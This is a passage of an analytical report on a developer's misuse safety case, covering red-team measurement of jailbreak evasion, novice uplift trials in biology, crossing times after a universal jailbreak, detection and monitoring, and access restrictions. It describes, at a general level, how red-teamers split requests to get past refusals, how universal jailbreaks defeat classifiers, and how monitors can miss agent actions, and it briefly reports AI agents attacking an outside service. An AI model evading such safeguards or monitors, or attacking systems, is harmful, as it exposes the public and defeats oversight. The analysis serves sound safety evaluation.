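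Most of the remaining risk comes from a few very persistent people. The 10 twelve-month attempts account for 0.15 of the 0.21 successes expected with safeguards. If each had a 2.7% chance of success instead of 1.5%, the uplift would reach the threshold. Experts would struggle to tell these two figures apart by judgement. A randomized trial would hardly help, because by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would need roughly 2,200 people in each group, each working for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

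### How red teams measure evasion time

The estimate of $E(r)$ comes from the red team's recorded hours. Clymer and colleagues want the team to include both contractors and members of the public. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than the others. Members of the public can take part through a bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests.

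The rules favour the red-teamers, who can word a request however they like, split it into parts and combine pieces of several answers. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice would need particular information at particular stages.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026) reports that ten models tested on misuse tasks rarely refused step-by-step requests, even when the same model recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. A red team that had to ask for everything at once would make such safeguards look much stronger than they are.

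Red-teamers need a way to know when they have succeeded. In the example safety case, they don't know the correct answer beforehand, and they can submit an answer for grading at most once every five minutes, with no penalty for a wrong one. A heavy penalty would be more realistic, since a novice who acts on wrong information loses time. Telling red-teamers the answer in advance would be more cautious, because they could notice and correct the model's mistakes. It would also address the problem of red-teamers remembering an answer from an earlier round.

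The developer uses a separate test to work out how many hours to add for account bans. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts estimate how much easier this would be for someone willing to break the law. Suppose a replacement account takes 20 hours to get. If a member of the main red team would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 60 hours to that person's evasion time. The developer needs to repeat the ban test only when the identity checks change.

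AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests parts separately and combines the results. But adding up the time it takes to defeat each part could overstate the protection, because an attacker who has learned to open accounts cheaply can use many of them to look for jailbreaks and accept that most will be banned.

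Finally, the developer combines the red-teamers' curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone worked. The risk estimate depends heavily on this extrapolation. In the invented example, the twelve-month attempts contribute most of the risk, but few red-teamers will spend a year on one model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is difficult and therefore recommend testing continuously throughout deployment.

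### Assumptions that could understate the risk

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. The most doubtful is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires, and not by making people more persistent. A novice who would have given up after three months might continue if the assistant kept producing what looked like progress. In the invented example, if 10 of the 30 three-month novices carried on for twelve months, the safeguarded model's uplift would rise from 0.08 to 0.21, just above the threshold, even though the safeguards were no weaker.

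The same assumption rules out the possibility that the assistant makes attacks more damaging, since $D$ is the same with and without the assistant. A related assumption fixes the number of attempts per year. If the assistant's release led to 58 more attempts in the same proportions, the uplift would again pass 0.20. It would also do so if the damage per success rose by 58%.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that nobody can succeed in under two weeks. This is reasonable if the slow part is laboratory work. If an assistant enabled someone to succeed in ten days, the calculation would leave out such attempts, because it counts only longer ones.

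The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes doesn't require this, because expected values add up whether or not the attempts are connected. But the average doesn't show how bad a year could be if many novices used the same jailbreak. And if one novice publishes a working method, everyone else's chances go up, which raises the expected number.

The equation that shifts the success curve also holds only if novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with the unsafeguarded model. But they would adapt, perhaps by asking the assistant only for what they could not find elsewhere. They would then spend less time evading safeguards, so the equation could understate the risk.

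The equation can also give implausibly low estimates of risk. If the safeguards are strong enough, the shifted curve falls below the curve for novices without AI, which assumes that people would spend a year trying to get past the filters and never turn to a textbook. Suppose the equation gave the twelve-month novices a 0.5% chance of success. The uplift would be −0.02, and releasing the assistant would appear to make the world safer. A cautious developer would never let $p_{\text{post}}$ fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

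The other assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number at an upper limit. That is cautious when the developer tests patching, because red-teamers then get more out of each jailbreak before the developer fixes it. In the equation, however, an overestimate makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. If a novice needs 20 requests for a month's progress but the developer assumes 40, the equation counts the time needed to evade the safeguards 40 times instead of 20. The developer should therefore use a high figure in the patching test and a low one for $Q$.

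### What trials with novices show

Red-team results affect only the figure for the safeguarded model. The 0.73 figure a developer needs for its worst case depends on how much a model without safeguards would help novices. Clymer and colleagues refer to "PPP synthesis" when they define their inputs, presumably meaning potential pandemic pathogens, so biology is the obvious place to look for evidence of that help.

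*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks modelling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause disease. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

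The main outcome required participants to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

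They also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

In the invented example, the unsafeguarded model multiplies expected successes by 6.6, from 0.13 to 0.86. Using the trial's multipliers instead gives very different results:

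| Multiplier | Expected successes per year | Uplift without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 0.34 | 0.21 |

At the central estimate, the developer would not need safeguards, but at the upper limit, the risk would be just over the threshold. A trial with 153 participants can't establish whether the model's risk is above or below that threshold.

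This use of the trial is crude. The multiplier applies to a single task, but an attack involves many. If a model made each of three stages 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, as the pooled analysis estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI might help with those steps more or less than with the tasks tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

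### Whether newer models would help more

A later reanalysis suggests that the trial's results would not hold for current models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reexamined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right DNA fragments, a problem participants could solve at a computer.

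According to the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had requested the right fragments but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice at this point and that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. These findings weaken the argument that a lack of practical skill would stop novices anyway, though they don't show that novices with the newer models would succeed.

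Trials on computers find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Using 4.16 as the multiplier in the invented example would give an unsafeguarded uplift of 0.41, twice the threshold. However, answering questions correctly is only part of an attack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial.

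Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest is a small planning exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either the new model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant.

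The uplift model measures what Beam adds to a world that already has Kimi K3. Clymer and colleagues are ambiguous about this baseline. Their summary describes a world without the developer's own assistant, while their formal definition describes one without any AI assistant. The choice matters because a baseline that includes other companies' models gives a lower uplift.

Other studies report effects of different sizes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023, several of which found no significant uplift. One trial found that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, by a factor of 1.70. The trials differ in their tasks and measures, so a developer can't simply average their results. Their choice of participants may also hide some of the risk.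 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

Even a precise multiplier for success at laboratory tasks could not be used directly as a multiplier for risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The doubling is their judgement, but a developer that put the fivefold figure straight into the uplift model would get a much higher risk than these forecasters expect.

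Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is better than having none. More trials would narrow the uncertainty, but they take a long time. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the laboratory trial's co-authors, recommends a new trial every six months and adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. A developer releasing a model at the end of 2026 has to estimate its success curve from laboratory results on models more than a year older.

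## Setting a deadline for restricting access after safeguards fail

If the safeguards in the invented example collapsed, uplift would climb from 0.08 to 0.73, far above the threshold of 0.20. The climb would take time, so a developer that restricted access early enough could keep uplift below the threshold. The time available, called the crossing time, runs from the collapse of the safeguards until risk passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues estimate the crossing time with a simulation and compare it with the developer's response deadline, the one month it allows itself to bring risk down after identifying the danger.

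### Simulating the collapse

The simulation follows a deployment day by day. Novices start their attempts on random days and keep trying for different lengths of time, in line with the experts' estimates. A universal jailbreak appears on a day the developer chooses. Each novice's chance of success follows the curve for the safeguarded model until that day, then rises as it would with the unsafeguarded model. The developer adds up the successes expected on each day, converts them into harm per year, and averages many runs because the random starting days make any single run uneven.

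Many novices are already partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears, and they keep the progress they have made. The simulation finds the point on the unsafeguarded model's curve that has the same chance of success as the novice has now, and moves the novice along that curve from there. In the invented example, a novice who has worked with the safeguarded model for 11 months has a 1.36% chance of success. Someone with the unsafeguarded model would have reached the same chance in 3.8 months. After one more month with the jailbreak, the novice is at the 4.8-month point on that curve and has a 1.8% chance of success, compared with 1.5% if the safeguards had held.

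Risk rises gradually even though the safeguards fail all at once, because an attempt that ends the day after the jailbreak appears has had one day of extra help, while one that ends six months later may have had six months. In the published run, risk levels off after many months of deployment, climbs quickly once the jailbreak appears, and levels off again at a higher rate. It crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month deadline is short enough.

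The result depends on three assumptions. One, which is probably cautious, is that a model whose safeguards have failed is as helpful as one without safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than the unguarded model's, though the red-teamers had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed.

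Another assumption is that a novice's progress depends only on the assistant and the novice's current chance of success, not on how the novice got there. This may be too optimistic. If a jailbroken model solves the few problems that someone has been stuck on for eight months, that person could advance much faster than a beginner who reached the same chance of success with the model's help.

The third assumption is that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their spacing. People might hurry to start before the developer fixes the weakness. Long attempts begun then would add little risk in the first weeks, because they would not have finished, but they would make the risk rise more steeply later.

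### Mistakes in the pseudo-code

The pseudo-code for the simulation, as printed in an appendix to the paper, counts a novice's earlier progress twice. It looks up the chance of success on the unsafeguarded model's curve, which already includes everything the novice achieved before the jailbreak, and then adds the earlier progress again. The novice whose chance of success went from 1.36% to 1.8% would be given 3.16% instead. In the invented example, expected successes would double from 0.21 to 0.42 a year on the day of the jailbreak, and uplift would jump to 0.29 before anyone had asked the model a question. Deleting the addition corrects the error.

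Double counting exaggerates the risk, so it would make the crossing time too short and the developer too cautious. A second apparent mistake is more worrying. The code weights each day by the chance that an attempt lasts that long, but it measures the length from the start of the deployment instead of the start of the attempt. If a novice begins on day 200, the code treats day 210 as the novice's 210th day of work. Few novices persist that long, so the code gives too little weight to attempts that begin late in the deployment.

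The program that produced the published curve may contain neither mistake, but a reviewer asked to accept a crossing time should run it rather than rely on a description.

### The timing condition

To keep risk below the threshold, the developer has to find the jailbreak, decide what to do, and carry out the decision before the crossing time runs out:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{restrict}}<t_{\text{cross}}$$

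The response deadline starts when the developer identifies the danger, so it covers only the decision and the restriction. The crossing time starts earlier, when the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues compare the one-month deadline directly with the three-month crossing time, which leaves out the time before the developer notices the jailbreak. With their figures, a developer that uses its full month has to discover a secret jailbreak within two months, and the safety case includes no claim that it will.

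One footnote suggests a different reading, describing the month as the time the developer needs "to notice and mitigate risk", which would include detection. The sums then work, but the promise becomes much harder to keep, because a company can decide how soon to act on what it learns but can't ensure that it learns of a secret within a month. The footnote also contradicts the wording of claim C2.1.

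The monthly forecasts do not solve the problem, because each one starts from the risk that the developer has measured. If a jailbreak has been in use for two months without the red team knowing, the forecast starts too low, and the month it covers ends three months after the collapse. The safety case also needs a claim, supported by evidence, that the developer will detect a collapse within a stated time. The worst-case forecast in C2.2.4 would then have to cover the detection time plus the month for the response.

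An average detection time is not enough to support that claim. Suppose a secret jailbreak has the same chance of being discovered each day until it is found. If detection took two months on average, about 37% of jailbreaks would stay hidden for longer than two months. To find 95% of them within two months, the developer would have to reduce the average to about 20 days.

### Crossing times in the invented example

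Suppose uplift in the invented example rose evenly from 0.08 to 0.73 over twelve months. It would reach the threshold after rising by 0.12, which is 18% of the full increase and would take about 2.2 months. A developer with a one-month deadline for restricting access would therefore have about 1.2 months to detect the jailbreak. If the same increase took seven days, uplift would reach the threshold after about 31 hours.

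Assuming that uplift rises evenly simplifies the calculation but favours the developer. Applying the simulation's rules to the table of attempts, with straight lines between the points, gives a crossing time of only 19 days. Most of the attempts in the table last one month or three, so novices soon finish attempts in which they had the jailbreak for much of the time. Uplift therefore rises quickly at first, reaching 0.47 after three months, and then more slowly, reaching 0.73 after twelve.

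| Case | Crossing time | Time left for detection if the response takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Published simulation | 3 months | 2 months |
| Invented example, even rise over twelve months | 2.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Invented example, simulation's rules | 19 days | None |
| Invented example, even rise over seven days | 1.3 days | None |

In the 19-day case, a developer that took its full month would miss the deadline even if it learned of the jailbreak immediately. The final level of risk is the same as in the even twelve-month rise, so a developer can infer little from it about how long it has. The mixture of short and long attempts, which experts have to estimate by judgement, matters just as much.

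These calculations assume that every novice has the jailbreak, which is too pessimistic if it stays secret. If only some novices had it, uplift would rise by that share of 0.65, and it would pass 0.20 only if the jailbreak reached more than about 18% of attempts. A jailbreak that one person keeps secret may therefore never push uplift past the threshold, and the developer will quickly learn of one posted on a popular website. The danger is a jailbreak that spreads among people who want to cause harm without reaching anyone who would report it.

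### Finding a jailbreak that nobody has reported

Anthropic described its detection methods in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks, searches its own traffic for signs of them, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. Those companies also look for stolen access keys belonging to customers who are exempt from Anthropic's classifiers.

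The bounties ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person took about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, so the top reward came to $520 an hour. A bounty works only if it is worth more to the finder than a private sale, and the company said it would look for evidence that universal jailbreaks were selling for more elsewhere.

Safeguards that are harder to break may also make a successful break harder to notice. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that outside testers found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. When a jailbreak costs $300, many people will find one and some will report it. Few people will look for one that costs $14,000 or more, and a single finder could keep the method hidden for a long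 time. The $14,000 lower limit is within the $30,000 budget of the novice in the example safety case, though the true cost could be far higher.

Monitoring can catch people who don't want to be paid. Classifiers that screen conversations in real time have to be fast and use little computing power. A monitor that analyzes stored conversations later can use more computing power and detect more, but, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges, it can't intervene right away. A delay of a day or two is acceptable for harm that takes months. Limits on how long the company may keep conversations are a bigger obstacle, because logs of the first uses of a newly discovered method may already have been deleted.

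Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can also help measure detection, since one of its stated aims is to test whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks. When a participant reports a success, the company can check whether its monitors had already flagged that person's conversations, and how long they took. Over many reports, this gives a detection rate and a range of delays, which are much better evidence than a description of the monitoring system. These figures are probably too favourable, though, because bounty hunters have less reason than criminals to disguise what they are doing.

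Clymer and colleagues rely most on continuous red-teaming. Any universal jailbreak the red team finds would raise the estimated risk and start the response, even if the attacker is using a different one. But the developer would then patch the red team's jailbreak, see the estimate fall, and conclude that the danger had passed, while the attacker's might still work. Anthropic found that training on known attacks protects against similar ones and, to a lesser degree, against different ones. A patch for one jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the developer has blocked another it hasn't seen.

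Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from a secret jailbreak. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists did, or buy it from someone who sold only to people who kept quiet. This judgement about how a market behaves is plausible, but the company gave no figures for how long past jailbreaks had stayed hidden.

Anthropic expected publicly known universal jailbreaks that work well to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Even such short periods add up if attackers keep what they learn. If we crudely assume that uplift in the invented example rises linearly with the share of days on which a jailbreak is available, it would be 0.145 at one day in ten and 0.21 at one day in five. The second figure is just over the threshold, even though no single jailbreak lasted long enough to push uplift past it. Anthropic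 also expected such jailbreaks to weaken the model's answers, which would reduce these figures.

According to The Decoder, after the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, the company began setting up a team to monitor the channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This helps with jailbreaks reported outside working hours, but not with those that nobody reports.

### Deciding and acting in time

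A developer that receives a warning has to decide whether it is real. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the procedures cybersecurity teams use for this. An analyst classifies each alert as a real incident, harmless activity such as an authorised security test, or a false alarm. Real incidents go to the head of the security team and then to the executive responsible for security. If there are too many false alarms, staff stop taking alerts seriously, and a real one may wait in the queue.

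A late trigger can delay the response more than the meetings do. For biological weapons, one example trigger from O'Brien and colleagues is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. By then, an attacker may be nearly finished. A developer working to a crossing time should start its response when it confirms that a universal jailbreak exists, without waiting for signs that anyone is using it.

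A developer will probably spend most of the month trying to repair its safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. In a test on about 16,000 red-team prompts, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. The company expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness. A developer facing such an attack could spend the whole month on a repair and still not finish it.

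Counting back from the crossing time is a safer way to set the deadline for restricting access. With the even rise over twelve months, the crossing time is about 67 days. If the developer finds the jailbreak on day 40 and needs two days to cut off access, it has 25 days for repairs, which is less than the month it had committed to. If it can't tell how old the jailbreak is, it should assume the earliest date its logs allow.

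Cutting off access can be quick. Anthropic received the government's order on June 12, 2026, and Willison (2026), a software developer testing the connection with a script, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. Deciding to restrict access without an order is harder. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to name in advance who can order a restriction and who takes over if that person is unavailable. They also mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. Giving many people the power to restrict access makes a late response less likely but a needless shutdown more likely.

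Rehearsals can replace some of these guesses with measurements. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely or very damaging events, and for behaviour nobody has foreseen, so that they know what temporary measures to take while they investigate. A drill that begins with an alert does not test detection, which is the least certain part. To include it, a developer could have a red-teamer use a working jailbreak on the live service without telling the monitoring staff. It could then time how long they take to notice, decide on a response, and restrict access on a test copy of the service. The slowest results, and those from weekends and holidays, matter more than the average.

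### What attackers keep after access ends

The timing condition treats the problem as over when access ends, but people retain what they learned from the model. In the invented example, a novice who begins a twelve-month attempt on the day of the jailbreak has a 1% chance of success after three months, a level that takes a year to reach without AI. If the developer withdraws the model at that point, the novice still has nine months left. If the chance of success continued to rise at the rate for novices without AI, 0.1 percentage points a month, it would end at about 1.9% instead of 1%.

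Risk therefore falls only as the affected attempts end. Under the simulation's rules, if the developer withdrew the model three months after the jailbreak, uplift would fall from 0.47 to about 0.30 after one month and take almost two months to drop below 0.20. The top claim would be false throughout that time, even though nobody had access to the model. A developer that restricts access before the crossing time avoids this, but must still wait for the remaining risk to fade.

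The problem is more serious if a novice can get the useful help quickly. Anthropic considered the possibility that a novice might get a good plan from the model within a short period and then spend months carrying it out alone. The developer would then have only a few days to prevent the harm, even though the harm itself would take months. Anthropic left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice, but it said it had no confident view of how likely they were. If they are likely, the deadline depends on how long a novice needs the model, and a crossing time of three months overstates how long the developer has to act.

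### Harms too fast for a monthly deadline

Clymer and colleagues offer no solution for harms that develop too quickly to allow a month of deliberation. In the seven-day case, if a jailbreak appeared on a Friday evening, risk would cross the threshold 31 hours later, before Sunday morning.

OpenAI now works to a much shorter deadline inside the company. In August 2026 it was preparing Astra, a model it thought might be able to break into hardened systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it introduced in response. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful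 automated systems, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause should come within about an hour of the first sign, compared with roughly 720 hours in the example safety case.

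The rule also settles what happens when people can't agree. OpenAI pauses when there is doubt, whereas the hypothetical developer's one-month deadline leaves room for debate. However, the rule still depends on staff carrying it out as the company expects.

A developer could not apply the same rule unchanged to a public service. OpenAI's rule stops a single activity, such as a training run or an evaluation, and causes some delay for the company. Stopping a public model whenever an alert remained unexplained for 30 minutes would interrupt every customer, perhaps several times a week. A company could suspend only the account that caused the alert, but if that account had used a universal jailbreak, other people could keep using the same jailbreak.

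O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where people would respond too slowly. Their example is a filter that blocks the design of a new pathogen before the user sees it, because restricting access afterwards would be useless. This works only if the filter detects the request, and the worst-case assumption is that it doesn't. The developer therefore needs another measure that still works after the jailbreak, unless it has already withheld the capability from most users.

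OpenAI estimates that fast monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. When it announced the rule, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The clock starts only when the monitoring raises a concern, so neither 30-minute period would begin if the detectors missed something an agent did.

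## Choosing a form of access restriction

A response deadline helps only if the developer can apply a restriction in time and that restriction works against someone who has already defeated the safeguards. Some restrictions fail because they rely on the same classifiers that a universal jailbreak gets past. Others work without recognising dangerous requests, but they usually disrupt legitimate users more.

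### From structured access to safety cases

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named the general approach "structured access" in 2022. Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated whether to publish their code and models. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can also let people use a model through a cloud service without handing it over. The developer can allow safe uses and refuse dangerous ones, but must also stop users from copying or modifying the model, because a user with a modified copy could ignore the restrictions.

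In 2025, Google DeepMind made access restrictions part of its approach to misuse, alongside security for the weights, monitoring and safety measures in the model itself. Limiting a dangerous model to vetted users and approved uses gives attackers fewer opportunities to reach it. It also changes the safety case. A developer with a public model has to argue that its safeguards can withstand anyone, but a developer who gives access only to vetted users can argue that few people who would misuse the model pass the vetting, and that the safeguards only have to withstand those few.

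Surveys of the field now list access control as a separate safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, divides current practice into five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, training the model further to make it safer, monitoring its use, controlling access, and evaluating it before release. The Frontier Model Forum uses "access control" to cover who may use a model, what they may use it for, and what the model may do to outside systems. A developer can enforce this last kind of limit in its own apps, but has less control when customers connect the model to their own tools through an API.

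### The options, from usage limits to withdrawal

The table sets out seven forms of restriction, with rough estimates of how long each takes to apply.

| Restriction | Effect on risk | Time to apply | Cost to legitimate users | After a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Slows each attacker | Minutes | Heavy users have to wait | Works, unless attackers open more accounts |
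| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Lowers capability | Immediate if classifiers exist | Worse answers to some harmless questions | Fails, unless every request goes to the weaker model |
| Stricter refusals for suspect accounts | Lowers capability for some attackers | Immediate for flagged accounts | Wrongly flagged users lose help | Mostly fails |
| Identity checks | Reduce anonymity and make bans last | Weeks for existing users | Less privacy, some wrongful rejections | Work against people the checks deter or exclude |
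| Capabilities reserved for vetted users | Fewer potential attackers have them | Days or weeks per applicant | Delays, and exclusion of some individuals | Depends on whether the public model has the same capabilities |
| Release to named partners | Very few potential attackers have the model | In place from the first day | Almost everyone goes without | Works against outsiders |
| Full withdrawal | Ends everyone's access | Hours | Everyone loses the model | Works, but attackers keep what they learned |

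Usage limits still work after a jailbreak because they restrict the number of requests regardless of content, but they have to be very tight to stop a patient novice. Suppose that in the invented example a universal jailbreak exists, and a usage limit makes every novice progress at half speed. A twelve-month attempt would then get only as far as a six-month attempt does without the limit. If we interpolate linearly between the points in the table of attempts, uplift would settle at 0.23 instead of 0.73, still above the threshold of 0.20. The example safety case assumes three useful requests a day, so halving the pace would mean allowing only one or two, and few customers would pay for such a service.

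Limits are more useful against long automated attacks, such as the 15-hour runs in AISI's December test. A cap on how long the model can work without a person present would interrupt such attacks, but also legitimate jobs of the same length.

When a classifier detects a risky request to one of Anthropic's Fable models about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. However, those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, and a universal jailbreak would by definition evade them.

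As a cruder fallback, a developer could send every request to a weaker model. No jailbreak could prevent this because no classifier would be involved. Customers would still have a working service, so managers might be more willing to order this than a shutdown. It would help only if the weaker model was safe enough even when jailbroken.

Stricter refusals, such as those Astra gives to flagged accounts, affect only users already under suspicion. OpenAI also uses more context when monitoring these accounts. A method that gets past the normal refusals would probably get past the stricter ones too, and an attacker with a new account might never be flagged.

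Identity checks reduce anonymity, which makes bans harder to evade and may deter people who fear prosecution. But someone with real documents and no criminal record can still pass. Checking millions of existing customers would take weeks, so a developer facing a deadline would have to lock out everyone it hadn't checked and let people return as they verified themselves. For most customers, this would at first be the same as a withdrawal.

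### What a jailbreak can unlock

A developer can reserve capabilities for vetted users by giving only those users access to the model, or by releasing the model to the public with safeguards that block the reserved uses. Only the first approach reliably withstands a universal jailbreak. With the second, a universal jailbreak gives any member of the public the reserved capabilities.

Identity checks can be tied to individual answers. In one proposed system, a classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, and the user receives the answer only with the right verification, such as a confirmed affiliation with a laboratory. A user therefore can't get access just by claiming to be a researcher. The verification doesn't help if a jailbreak makes the classifier put a dangerous answer in a harmless category.

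A developer can also let people receive a model's results without letting them prompt it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that its restricted Mythos 5 model would scan code for customers of Claude Security, a product that lists vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Customers get the findings but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products in this way.

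A code-scanning product is harder to jailbreak than a chatbot because the attacker can't type instructions. But an attacker might hide instructions in the code to be scanned, or submit someone else's code to learn its weaknesses. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns, so the protection depends partly on how well it can check ownership.

### Restricting access from the first day

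A developer that restricts access only after a failure has to do so before the crossing time. If potential attackers never had access to the model, the developer doesn't face this deadline, because even a universal jailbreak is useless to someone who can't send the model a request.

In the invented example, suppose the developer releases the model only to vetted organisations, with no safeguards. If vetting excluded three-quarters of attempts, uplift would fall from 0.73 to about 0.18, which is below the threshold. It would stay there while the model was in service, even if the developer detected nothing. This assumes that attackers who pass vetting are no more dangerous than those who don't. In practice they might be better educated and better funded, in which case the developer would need to exclude a larger share of attempts.

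Restricting access from the start keeps the model from most legitimate users, even if no jailbreak ever appears, whereas a restriction held in reserve affects them only once the developer uses it. Developers therefore often start with a small group and widen access as their safeguards improve. Each time they widen access, the safety case depends more on the safeguards and on the developer reacting quickly if they fail.

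This approach also needs vetted users to keep their access to themselves, and Mythos Preview suffered a breach despite its small circle of users.

### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has moved from restricting a whole model to restricting some of its uses. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to find the flaws first.

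On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing's initial group of roughly 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners were based in more than 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

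In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Testing may have finished that week, but an outside reviewer would want to know what evidence changed the company's assessment.

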